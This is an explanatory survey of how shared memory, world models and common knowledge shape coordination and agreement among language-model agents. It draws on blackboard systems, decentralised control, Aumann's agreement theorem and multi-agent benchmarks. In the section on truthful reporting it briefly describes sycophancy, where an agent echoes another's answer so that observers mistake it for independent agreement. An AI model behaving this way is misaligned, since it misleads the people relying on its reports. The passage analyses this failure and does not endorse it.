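# How shared memory and world models affect coordination and disagreement among AI agents

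## Shared memory, world models and what it means for agents to agree

In a system of several AI agents, shared memory is any store of information that more than one agent can read or write. An agent here is a model, currently most often a large language model, that works on a task in steps by using tools or sending messages. Developers split a job among several agents and add shared memory so that one agent can use what another has found. Shared memory also changes what the agents take to be true. Agents that read the same notes may come to give the same answers, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether they agree because the evidence is good or because they all read the same bad note.

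Suppose an online shop's checkout page stops working at 2 p.m., and the owners set three agents to find out why. The web agent reads the web server's logs, which show requests timing out while they wait for the database. The database agent reads the database's logs, which show it refusing new connections. The deployment agent reads the record of software releases and finds that a new version of the shop went live eight minutes before the failure. No agent can see another's logs, but all three write to a shared notebook. The new release caused the failure by opening a database connection for every visitor and never closing it, but no single log shows all of this.

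### Store, context, world model, belief

The notebook is a shared store, a term that also covers a common file, a database or a message board. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, defines shared memory in much the same way and notes that it needs care because what one agent or user writes may affect another.

An agent does not work from the store directly. It works from its context, the text that the model receives at the moment it produces its next output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for what memory contributes to it:

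$$\text{context}_i(t) = R(M_i, q_i) \cup R(M_{\text{shared}}, q_i)$$

Here $M_i$ is the private store of agent $i$, $M_{\text{shared}}$ is the common one, $q_i$ is the agent's search query, and $R$ is the step that retrieves the matching entries. Because each agent has its own query, agents can share a store and still have different contexts. For example, if the web agent searches the notebook for "timeout" and the database agent searches it for "connection", they get different entries.

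A world model is an agent's representation of the state of its surroundings and how they change, either written out or learned in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for systems that simulate a physical environment by repeatedly taking in an action and predicting the next state. For the agents at the shop, a world model might be just a diagram of which machine depends on which, plus the rule that web requests pile up when the database stops responding. An agent can be right about the current state but wrong about how it will change. For example, it may know that the connections have run out but wrongly expect a restart to fix the problem permanently.

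Here, an agent's belief about a fact is what it answers, or acts on, when the question comes up. This definition implies nothing about inner experience. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) borrows a related notion from the mathematics of decisions under partial information. It treats an agent's memory as its "belief state", a summary of past events that stands in for a true state the agent cannot observe. The two notions can differ, because an entry may sit in the database agent's memory for an hour without entering its context, and during that hour it doesn't affect any answer.

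The operational notion is more useful for studying disagreement because an experimenter can test it by asking each agent separately what caused the failure and comparing the answers. A divergence is a difference between the agents' beliefs about the same fact, whether or not it shows in what they say or do. The notion has a weakness, because an agent's private answer may not match what it does or what it tells the group. For example, an agent may name the release as the cause and then restart the database anyway. Experimenters therefore have to state whether they measured private answers, statements to the group, or actions.

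### What agents can share

Agents share the most when they have a common transcript, where each agent receives everything that any of them has written. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, built a system close to this. In each round, a control unit picks agents, which receive the whole content of a common board as their prompt and write their output back to it. The agents have no memory of their own, but their contexts still differ because they have different instructions, such as to plan or to criticise, and because agents whose messages conflict can debate in a private part of the board. Each agent also uses a model picked at random from a set of two.

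More often the agents fetch only what they look for, from a document or a key-value store (a store that keeps a value under each name). The choice affects whether a disagreement stays on record. A simple key-value store can hold only one value under the name "suspected cause". If the latest write replaces the earlier one, a rule that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes as simple but lossy, the deployment agent's "new release" erases the database agent's "full disk", and an agent that arrives later finds no sign of a dispute. A document can hold both claims. Labels also help. According to *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025), entries in a shared memory typically record who added them, when, and what kind of data they contain.

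A developer can also have agents share only part of their memory. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) describes three layouts, which are a local one where each agent keeps a private store, a shared one with a single central store, and a hybrid. In the hybrid, each agent keeps the history of its own tasks, while the team shares its procedures and its statistics on teamwork. The web agent would then share its method for reading server logs but not its record of the logs it has read.

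A message channel is narrower than a shared store because each message reaches only its recipients. If the database agent tells only the web agent about the connections, the deployment agent's context doesn't change. But a channel becomes a store if it keeps its messages where every agent can look them up. Ding and colleagues count the message pool of MetaGPT, an early framework for teams of agents, as effectively shared state.

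Agents can also work from a shared, explicit map of their environment. *ARIADNE* (2026) recounts how robotics engineers have used shared boards to join perception, planning and execution around a single world model. A notebook can hold conflicting claims about whether a door is open, but a map usually shows only one, so a wrong observation can go straight into every agent's plan.

Finally, agents that run on the same model share knowledge before they communicate. Hu and colleagues count knowledge in the weights as a form of memory, which they call parametric. If training has strongly biased the model toward the explanation that checkout failures come from full disks, all three agents may offer that guess without having read each other's. The three guesses are then hardly three pieces of evidence. And since no agent wrote the claim down, there is no entry to trace or correct.

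A newer design stores shared memory in a form between text and weights. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes LatentMAS, a system in which agents pool the internal numerical states that a model computes as it works. A person cannot simply read these states the way they could read a notebook.

### From blackboards to shared agent memory

The idea is half a century older than language models. Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, identifies the first blackboard system as Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program that evolved between 1971 and 1976. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by its builders Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes a set of independent programs that communicate only through a global database called the blackboard. Some recognise syllables or words, and others parse phrases. When the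 hypotheses on the blackboard meet a program's condition for acting, it may add a hypothesis or change an existing one. With a vocabulary of a thousand words, the system interpreted 90 percent of test sentences correctly.

Hearsay-II allowed for disagreement from the start. If the sound left it unclear whether the speaker had said "till" or "tell", both readings could stay on the blackboard, each with a credibility rating. A hypothesis gained credibility when others supported it, but only if the cluster they formed also fitted the recorded sound. Many later shared stores don't require this fit with the original data.

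In *Generative Communication in Linda* (1985), David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, proposed a way for programs on separate machines to communicate through a "tuple space", a shared pool of short ordered records. The programs need not be working on a common problem. The operation *out* adds a record, *read* copies one and leaves it in place, and *in* removes one. If no record matches, *read* and *in* wait until one does. A record belongs to no program once it is in the pool. The sender need not know which program will receive it, and may even have finished running before the receiver starts.

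In *Linda in Context* (1989), Carriero and Gelernter stressed that the Linda model leaves open how each program does its computation. Three years later, *Coordination languages and their Significance* argued more generally that coordination, the exchange of information among active agents, is separate from computation and deserves its own language. Their idea of coordination covered people as well as machines, and included programs that left files for later programs. Under this separation, two programs can exchange records without error and still interpret them in opposite ways, a problem Carriero and Gelernter had less reason to discuss.

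Builders of language-model agents worked through some of these problems again. According to Hu and colleagues, early frameworks gave each agent its own memory and had the agents pass messages. This kept agents from interfering with each other, but it led to duplicate work, fragmented context and communication overhead that grew with the team. The central stores that followed reduced duplication, but they became cluttered, allowed conflicting writes and lacked rules about which agents could read or change what.

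Han and Zhang revived the blackboard, under that name, in 2025. Their system averaged 81.7 percent over six sets of test questions, compared with 80.1 percent for a single Qwen model reasoning step by step, so the shared board added little accuracy on these tests.

By 2026 some researchers had turned to rules for governing shared memory. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates each agent's own memory from the institution's, and argues for an explicit procedure to select what enters the institution's memory. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists four ways shared memory fails: information leaks to agents with no right to it, outdated information keeps spreading, contradictions persist, and the record of where a claim came from is lost. The shop's notebook would have the last two problems if it contained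 both "disk full" and "disk has room" and nobody could tell which agent had measured the disk.

### From a note in the store to an action

Gelernter's operations treat writing a record and reading it as separate events, possibly hours apart. Agent memory involves more steps. In the formal scheme of Hu and colleagues, one operator turns an agent's findings into candidate entries, a second merges, corrects or discards entries, and a third retrieves some of them. The agent then chooses its action by a rule $a_t = \pi_i(o_t^i, m_t^i, Q)$, where $o$ is what the agent observes at that moment, $m$ is what it has retrieved and $Q$ is the task. Ding and colleagues add a check of the entry between writing and retrieval, which they call the missing gate.

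A fact can get lost at any of these steps. Suppose the database agent records in the store at 2:05 that all connections are in use. A cleanup routine may later shorten the entry to "database trouble", losing the useful detail. In Du's example, an instruction never to call the production database directly may survive the first round of summarising but be gone by the third.

Suppose the entry does survive. The web agent searches for "timeout", a word the entry does not contain, and misses it. Later it searches for "database" and retrieves the entry along with forty others. The entry is perhaps now in the middle of a long context, where Du notes that models recall information less reliably than at either end. Or the agent reads the entry and answers a question about it correctly, but still restarts the web server because its instructions put a restart first.

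In each of these breakdowns the web agent does the wrong thing, but the repairs differ: a fuller note, a better search, a shorter context or a change to the instructions. A log of what went into the store can reveal only whether the note was incomplete. The database agent faces the same limit as the human operators. After writing its note, it cannot conclude that the others know about the connections, let alone that this is common knowledge, which would require that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

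### Coordination, agreement and truth

Agents coordinate when their actions fit together. They agree when they hold equal beliefs about the same fact, and those beliefs are true when they match the world. These are easy to confuse because they usually occur together in a team that works well, but the shop example shows how they can occur separately.

Suppose the web agent suspects a memory shortage, the database agent suspects a full disk, and the deployment agent suspects a network fault. All three are wrong. But the notebook contains a list of tests, each agent signs up for one, and the tests don't interfere with each other. The agents coordinate perfectly, which requires only that they treat the list in the same way.

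Now suppose all three agents correctly conclude that the new release is to blame, and each immediately orders a rollback to the previous version. Together, the three orders take the shop back three versions, to one that cannot accept credit cards. The agents hold the same true belief but have not coordinated their actions.

The database agent might instead find yesterday's disk alarm, which has already been resolved, and copy it into the notebook. After the other two agents read it, all three answer that the disk is full. They agree, but they are wrong, because their answers all rest on the same outdated observation. All three then start deleting files and get in each other's way by removing logs that the others still need.

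An agent can also hold a true belief that the others don't share. The deployment agent may rightly blame the release while the others go on blaming the disk, and nobody acts on what it has found. If every agent gave the true answer to the same precise question, they would necessarily agree, but agents can also agree on a false answer.

In Han and Zhang's results, all the agents reached consensus on 89.8 percent of a sample of 1,140 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and a vote among them gave the right answer on 85.2 percent. Even if the vote was wrong on all of the 10.2 percent without consensus, the agents must have agreed on a wrong answer for at least another 4.6 percent, or about fifty questions. On 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the agents reached consensus on only 29.4 percent but got 72.6 percent right. Some of that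 gap may come from agents writing the same formula in different ways. The models date from 2024, and stronger ones would produce different figures.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the consensus rate (52.5 percent) is close to the accuracy rate (54.0 percent). These totals don't show whether the agents agreed on the same questions they got right, so they don't justify using one rate as a measure of the other.

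## What theory says about common information

Agents that share every observation can plan as a single agent would. If they share only some, each must choose an action without knowing everything the others have seen, which makes good plans much harder to find. Researchers in planning, control theory, distributed computing and economics have worked out what common information contributes in this situation. Most of their results predate language models and concern idealised agents that reason without error, so they apply to the agents at the shop only as far as those agents resemble the idealised ones.

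### Planning when each agent sees a part

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent sees the state of its surroundings and picks an action, which earns a reward and sets the probabilities of the next state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent gets only an observation that depends on the state, such as a line in a log. It can still plan by tracking the probability of each state given all it has observed, because those probabilities contain everything about the past that affects which action is best.

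Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, extend the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) to several agents with a common goal. In their decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, each agent follows a local policy, a rule that chooses its actions using only the history of its own observations. The reward depends on all the agents' actions. Before the agents act, a central planner who knows all the probabilities looks for the set of local policies with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps (a finite horizon).

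The split makes planning harder. When the horizon is shorter than the number of states, solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, or as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Solving a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is NEXP-complete, or as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm can exist for Dec-POMDPs, and that one probably doesn't exist for POMDPs. Exact methods for POMDPs take exponential time, while a Dec-POMDP most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

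In the proof, two agents face a huge grid. Each learns the position of one square, but not the other agent's, and must choose a tile for it. They lose a point if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't match, or if both have the same square and choose different tiles. To be sure of losing no points, they must agree beforehand on one tiling of the whole grid in which all neighbouring tiles match. The difficulty is that a short problem can require an enormous plan. A grid with about a million squares on each side takes only 80 steps of observation to set up.

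If the agents could tell each other their positions, they would need only two tiles that fit together, which they could look up in a list. Communication can simplify any Dec-POMDP in a similar way. Suppose that at every step, before anyone acts, each agent truthfully sends its observation to all the others, and that sending it doesn't reduce the reward. The agents then all have the same combined observation, so the Dec-POMDP becomes a POMDP, and each agent can work out what a single planner would do and carry out its own part.

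Communication usually takes time or other resources. Bernstein and colleagues mention two robots pushing a box, which may lose time by talking, and language-model agents use up space in their contexts when they communicate. With three or more agents, planning remains NEXP-complete even if their combined observations always determine the state exactly. The three logs at the shop may together be enough to identify the cause, but the agents benefit only if they combine the logs.

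### A coordinator who sees only what is shared

Most teams share part of what they observe. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, developed the common-information approach for such teams. In their model, agent $i$ chooses its action $U_t^i$ at time $t$ from its current observation $Y_t^i$, its private memory $M_t^i$ and a shared memory $C_t$:

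$$U_t^i = g_t^i(Y_t^i, M_t^i, C_t)$$

After each step, the agents copy some of their private information into the shared memory, following a rule fixed in advance. The shared memory only grows, and every agent has perfect recall of it.

Nayyar and colleagues then imagine a coordinator that sees only the shared memory. Because the best actions may depend on private information, the coordinator gives each agent a prescription, which is a rule for turning that agent's private information into an action. The web agent's prescription might be to restart the server if its log shows timeouts and otherwise to wait.

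The coordinator does not have to exist, because it uses only information that all the agents have. If they know its strategy, each can work out the prescriptions for itself. Nayyar and colleagues prove that any strategy for the coordinator can be converted into strategies for the separate agents with the same expected cost, and vice versa. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP. Its hidden state includes the agents' private information as well as the outside world, its observations are the new entries in the shared memory, and its actions are the prescriptions.

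Their smallest example shows how this reduces the search. Two agents see a common yes-or-no signal, each also sees a private one, and each has two possible actions. A strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of signals an agent might see, so each agent has $2^4 = 16$ strategies and the pair has 256. The coordinator knows the common signal and can treat its two values separately. For each value, each agent has four possible prescriptions and the pair has 16, so the coordinator compares 32 pairs in all.

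How much the method simplifies the problem depends on how much the agents share. If they share nothing, the coordinator has no information and must choose complete rules for every agent. If they share every observation before they act, each prescription is just an action and the problem is an ordinary POMDP. Nayyar and colleagues also cover cases in between, such as agents that share everything after a fixed delay or at regular intervals.

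They also show what a summary of the shared memory must preserve. Without any loss, the agents can replace its contents with the probabilities

$$\Pi_t = P(X_t, Y_t, M_t \mid C_t)$$

where $X_t$ is the state of the world and $Y_t$ and $M_t$ are the private observations and memories of all the agents. An ideal summary of the shop's notebook would therefore cover what the web agent has probably seen, as well as what is probably wrong with the checkout. The web agent's next action depends on its own log, and the others have to plan around that action.

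The approach relies on every agent having the same $C_t$. Agents that retrieve different entries from a notebook don't meet this condition, so they cannot work out the prescriptions the others are following.

### What a shared store cannot make common knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, rank the ways a group can know a fact. The weakest is distributed knowledge, where someone who combined everything the members know could work out the fact. The shop's agents are in this position before they write anything down. At the next level some member knows the fact, then everyone knows it, then everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fact is common knowledge when all of these levels hold, without end.

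The higher levels can matter even for a fact that everyone knows. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, two children, Alice and Bob, both have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew. He asks each child whether they can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and both answer no. Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known that he was the muddy one. Since he didn't know, she must be muddy, and Bob reasons the same way about himself. Without the announcement, Alice could not have counted on Bob knowing that anyone was muddy, so she could have learned nothing from his answer.

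Some actions require common knowledge. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. A does not know this, so A will not attack until B confirms. B sends a confirmation but cannot tell whether it has arrived, and knows that A will not attack without it. B therefore needs A to confirm receipt, and the same problem recurs after every message.

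No number of messages is enough. Suppose some plan worked with $k+1$ delivered messages but no plan worked with $k$. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that the generals attack together, the other general must attack even if the message is lost. The last message is therefore unnecessary, so $k$ would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that if messages may fail to arrive, they cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them.

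Reliable delivery doesn't always produce common knowledge. Suppose each message arrives either immediately or after exactly $\varepsilon$ seconds, and both sides know this. The sender must wait $\varepsilon$ seconds to be sure that the receiver has the message. The receiver doesn't know when the sender's wait began, so each further level of "I know that you know" takes another $\varepsilon$ seconds. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the two never reach it. If they share a clock and the message includes the time of sending, its arrival becomes common knowledge $\varepsilon$ seconds after that time.

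Halpern and Moses point out that if processors base their knowledge on the contents of a common memory, all the levels of knowledge collapse into one, and whatever is in the memory is common knowledge. But a language-model agent knows only the entries that have reached its context, so for that agent an entry in a shared notebook is more like a message that may not arrive.

A reliable store keeps an entry available until someone changes it, gives every reader the same words, and lets agents that arrive late catch up. It doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the entry, or that the writer can find out whether they have. Suppose the shop's old version works only with the old database layout. The deployment agent must restore the old version and the database agent must restore the old layout, and the shop loses orders if only one of them acts. The database agent writes a plan in the notebook,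 and the deployment agent reads it and adds a note saying so. But the deployment agent doesn't know whether the database agent has read that note. Each further confirmation adds one level of knowledge, as each messenger did for the generals.

Most cooperation doesn't need common knowledge. If the web agent only needs to know whether the disk is full, it can read one entry once. Halpern and Moses also describe weaker states of knowledge that real systems can reach. If a reliable broadcast reaches all agents within $\varepsilon$ seconds of each other, they can guarantee that they act within $\varepsilon$ seconds of each other. In a system that works in numbered rounds, they can know a fact "as of the end of round five". A developer can come close to the father's announcement by having the software put the same entry into every agent's context before the next round and tell each agent that every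 agent has received it. If even a short mismatch would cause damage, it may be safer to give both actions to one agent.

### Why honest Bayesians end in agreement

Common knowledge also limits how far beliefs can differ. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people with the same prior probabilities must have equal posterior probabilities for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge. A prior is the probability a person starts with, and a posterior is the probability after updating on evidence by Bayes' rule. The result holds even if the two people have seen different evidence and neither knows what the other saw.

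The proof uses everything that is common knowledge between the two people, called $K$. If $K$ includes the fact that the first person's posterior is 0.7, then every piece of evidence that person might have seen, given $K$, must lead to a posterior of 0.7. Averaging over those pieces of evidence, the probability of the event given $K$ alone is also 0.7. If the second person's posterior is commonly known to be 0.6, the same argument gives a probability of 0.6. But both people started from the same prior, which gives the event only one probability given $K$, so their posteriors cannot differ.

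Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* lists assumptions that Aumann's proof uses without stating. For example, the two people must have common knowledge that they share a prior and that each updates it by Bayes' rule. The theorem depends less on common knowledge being exact. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) shows that substantial disagreement about an event's probability remains impossible under a weakened form of common knowledge. The generals' problem alone is therefore no reason to dismiss the theorem for agents that use a notebook.

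Aumann did not say how posteriors become common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that two people with a common prior can get there by talking. They state their posteriors in turn, and each revises after hearing the other. An announcement may rule out some of what the speaker could have seen. The possibilities are finite, so eventually the announcements rule out nothing more. The posteriors are then common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also construct cases in which both people repeat the same conflicting posteriors for any chosen number of rounds before they suddenly agree.

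But agents can reach the agreement that the theorem describes without pooling what they know. Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin, see only their own result, and are asked for the probability that the coins differ. Each answers one half whether it sees heads or tails, because the other coin is equally likely to match or differ. Since the answers don't depend on what the agents saw, neither agent learns anything from the other, however often they repeat them. If one had reported "heads" instead, the other would have known for certain whether the coins differed. Similarly, groups in experiments often settle on an answer while only one member knows a decisive fact.

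Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that such cases are rare. With probability 1, the exchange leads in one step to the posterior that the agents would have reached by sharing their evidence directly. A small change to the example shows why. If each coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, an agent that sees heads gives a probability of 0.4 that the coins differ, and an agent that sees tails gives 0.6. Each agent can then infer the other's coin from the stated probability and work out whether the coins differ.

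However, the agents must report exact numbers. With coins that land heads 51 percent of the time, the two possible answers are 49 and 51 percent, and agents that round to the nearest ten percent would both say 50 percent again. Language-model agents often exchange only an answer or a rough degree of confidence, so they may have this problem, which is rare for ideal agents, more often. Having agents report what they observed as well as what they concluded is safer.

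### When a public signal gets too much weight

In the results so far, common information has done no harm, even when it was not enough for the agents to reach the answer. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, asked what happens when people want both to be right and to match one another. They had financial markets in mind, where a trader gains by guessing what other traders will do.

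In their model, everyone is trying to estimate an unknown number. They all see a public signal $y$, and person $i$ also sees a private signal $x_i$. Each signal equals the true number plus random noise, with the noise in each private signal independent of all the rest. Let $a$ be the precision of the public signal and $b$ that of a private signal, where precision is one divided by the variance of the noise. The coordination motive $r$, between 0 and 1, is the weight that each person puts on being close to the others' actions as opposed to the truth. In equilibrium, person $i$ chooses the action

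$$u_i = \frac{a\,y + b(1-r)\,x_i}{a + b(1-r)}$$

so the weight on the public signal is $a/(a + b(1-r))$. With $a = b = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, this is $1/1.5$, or two thirds. Someone who cared only about accuracy would give two equally precise signals a weight of one half each.

The extra weight comes from guessing what others think. Suppose a note that every agent has read puts the length of a repair at 60 minutes, while the database agent's own measurement suggests 30, and both are equally precise. The database agent's best estimate is 45 minutes, but it knows that the others have also read the note, and it expects their private measurements to average 45. It therefore expects their estimates to average 52.5 minutes, halfway between 60 and 45. It expects their guesses about one another's estimates to be even closer to 60. With $r = 0.5$, the agent combines all these levels and acts on 50 minutes.

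This makes the whole group more exposed to errors in the public signal, although no one has reasoned badly. The expected squared error of each action is 0.56, compared with 0.5 if everyone weighted the signals for accuracy alone. The loss is larger if only the group's average matters. In a large group the private errors cancel out, but everyone has the same public error, so the expected squared error of the average is 0.44 instead of 0.25. Although the public signal gets too much weight in this example, it still does much more good than harm, because each person's expected squared error would be 1 without it.

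Morris and Shin showed that with other values a more precise public signal can make things worse. Economists took this as a warning against openness by central banks, and Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the model in fact supports openness. More public precision does harm only if

$$\frac{a}{b} < (2r - 1)(1 - r)$$

The right-hand side is positive only when $r$ is above one half, and its maximum is one eighth, at $r = 0.75$. More public precision therefore does harm only if people care more about matching each other than about being right, and the public signal is at least eight times as noisy as a private one, measured by variance.

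The harmful range exists. With $r = 0.75$ and $b = 1$, the expected squared error is 1 without a public signal. It rises to 1.33 as public precision increases to one eighth, then falls, returning to 1 at a precision of one half. Above that, people are better off with the signal than without it. Svensson thought it very unlikely that a central bank, with its large staff of economists, would know so much less than a single trader. Nothing comparable assures the quality of a shared notebook. An alarm from yesterday can easily be eight times as noisy as a log that an agent has just read, and a developer who tells agents to reach a consensus may be giving them a high $r$.

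Morris, Shin and Tong, in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted Svensson's conclusions but noted that the original model assumes independent errors. They gave an example with $r = 0.5$ in which all private signals contain a common error. The central bank can publish either a signal without this error or one that contains it but has half the noise variance. In one version of the example, the expected squared error is 0.35 with the noisier signal and 0.39 with the more precise one. Svensson answered that the more precise signal is better in a version he found more sensible, where the bank's source contains less of the common error.

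This exchange may be more relevant to AI agents than the original result. If all the agents run on one model, their private judgements share that model's biases. If the same model also summarises the notebook, its summary may contain the same errors. A rougher measurement from an independent source could then help more than a polished summary.

In the model, coordination also has no value to the group, because one person's gain from matching the others is another's loss. Morris and colleagues note that economists who took into account how widely actions vary reached different conclusions. A team of agents can have good reasons to coordinate, such as to avoid deleting each other's logs, so some extra weight on the common note may be worth the loss of accuracy.

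### Language-model agents and the assumptions

The agreement theorem assumes common priors, Bayesian updating and truthful reports, and language-model agents satisfy none of these fully. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making agents' reasoning auditable, describes applying the theorem to debates between language models as a modelling assumption. Agents built on the same model start with similar beliefs, but different instructions can make those beliefs differ, so the agents only approximate a common prior. Agents built on different models are even less likely to share one. A common prior can also be wrong, so agents that share a model's bias toward blaming full disks may update correctly and still agree on the wrong cause.

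Studies of Bayesian updating have mixed results. If a Bayesian agent now gives the disk a probability of 0.6, the probabilities it expects to give after seeing more evidence must average 0.6, since otherwise it should change its estimate now. This is called the martingale property. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models violated it in controlled tests with synthetic data. *BASIL* (2025) cites a study in which models' updates were further from Bayes' rule than people's.

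Other studies are more favourable. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families after only the first stage of training, and found that larger and more capable models updated more coherently. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that it is reasonable to treat agents as approximately Bayesian when they repeatedly face the same situation under fixed rules. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also found roughly Bayesian updating, but it got worse as interactions went on. The kind of dialogue Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis describe may need many rounds, so the agents' updating could worsen before they finish.

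Even a good score in some of these studies would not show that a model updates as the theorem requires. The 2025 comparison and the study of strategic play both use the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, the correlation between a model's actual updates and those Bayes' rule requires. A model that always moved half as far as it should would get a perfect score. If two such agents with different evidence exchanged probabilities, they could draw the wrong conclusions, because each would assume the other had updated fully by Bayes' rule.

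Truthful reporting may be the hardest condition to meet. Language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whoever they are talking to. *BASIL* assesses this tendency against Bayes' rule. Suppose the agents with the 60 percent coins take turns reporting, and the second agent repeats whatever number the first one gives. The first agent sees heads, says 0.4, and hears 0.4 back. It would have heard the same number whatever the second coin showed, so it has learned nothing. An observer who sees only the two answers may mistake them for the considered agreement of two Bayesians.

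## One shared context, separate contexts and out-of-date copies

A developer can avoid many of these problems by using only one agent. A single agent with all three of the shop's logs in its context would need no notebook, messages or common knowledge. In a team, each agent works from only its own part of that context, plus whatever the others pass on.

### One agent against five kinds of team

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that passing information on can lose some of it but never add any. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question, $C$ everything in a single agent's context, and $M = g(C)$ the messages that the agents in a team write from the same material. A standard result, the data processing inequality, gives

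$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. An agent that has $C$ could write the same messages itself and then answer from them just as the team would. The best possible answer from $C$ is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible answer from $M$.

Real models don't make the best possible use of their context, especially when it is long or confusing. If a single agent in effect works from a degraded version of $C$, the inequality no longer guarantees that it has more information to work with than a team with good messages. The argument also leaves out the effort of reasoning. The message "the new release never closes its connections" contains less information than the logs, but it may be much easier for a model to use.

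In comparisons of teams with single agents, the team can often generate more text, which alone can improve its answers. Tran and Kiela gave both the same cap on thinking tokens, the units of text a model generates while reasoning, before it answers. They tested Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES and the four-step questions of MuSiQue. Both question sets require a model to connect several facts about the world. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and both sets.

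| Design | How the agents divide the work | Cap of 1,000 tokens | Cap of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Sequential | A planner sets steps, and each agent builds on the last | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Subtask-parallel | Agents solve separate parts at the same time | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Parallel roles | Two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all take the whole question | 38.1 | 42.3 |
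| Debate | Two agents answer, then criticise each other | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble | Several agents answer alone, and a judge picks one answer | 33.3 | 42.0 |

With a cap of 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent led every team by at least three points. At 10,000, three of the teams had almost caught up, but they used more of the allowance than the single agent did. With Qwen3 on FRAMES at the higher cap, the single agent used 1,307 thinking tokens on average and got 26.3 percent right, while the debating agents used 4,061 and got 24.0 percent. The cap is only a guide for the Gemini models, so their actual token use may have differed even though the researchers requested equal budgets.

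Most teams, however, did better than the single agent at a cap of 100 tokens, where the models hardly reason. Debate also beat the single agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, by 44.4 to 41.3 percent at 1,000 tokens.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered MuSiQue's 1,175 questions both as a single agent and as a sequential team, again at 1,000 tokens. Only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the team was right on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent never thought of and sometimes took it away from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the team got wrong, the correct answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final answer. The same happened in 9 of the 72 questions that only the single agent got wrong.

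Tran and Kiela also tested Qwen3 on MuSiQue with damaged context. With 30 percent of the tokens replaced by random ones, the single agent still led the sequential team, 24.3 percent to 21.7 percent. With 70 percent replaced, the team led, 22.5 percent to 20.0 percent. Masking 70 percent of the words also put the team slightly ahead, but deleting words or adding irrelevant sentences did not.

According to the appendix of the paper covered in The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, the researchers damaged the reasoning that the model had just generated, before it wrote its answer, and left the question unchanged. The article instead describes the damaged material as input text. The team may have held up better because each agent received the original question again and reasoned afresh. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a team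 whose notebook contains a false entry.

We also can't learn much about the shop from this study, because no agent in these teams started with evidence that the others lacked. They divided up the reasoning, whereas the shop's agents have to combine separate observations. The models are also old by now. With the newest one in the study, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and no cap on thinking, the single agent and the sequential team scored about the same, at 49.1 and 48.9 percent.

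### A formula for limited memory

*Modeling Response Consistency in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Helmi, 2025) uses a mathematical model to compare one shared context with several separate ones. In the model, statements about each topic arrive at random times but at a steady average rate $\lambda$ (a Poisson process). Some are correct and the rest are noise. A context keeps each statement for a time $M$ and then drops it, and noise about one topic can spread to related topics. The Response Consistency Index, which runs from 0 to 1, is meant to measure how reliably the system answers under these limits.

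For two equally busy and unrelated topics, the formulas reduce to

$$\text{RCI}_{\text{shared}} = (1 - x^2)(1 - n x^2), \qquad \text{RCI}_{\text{separate}} = (1 - x)^2(1 - n x)^2$$

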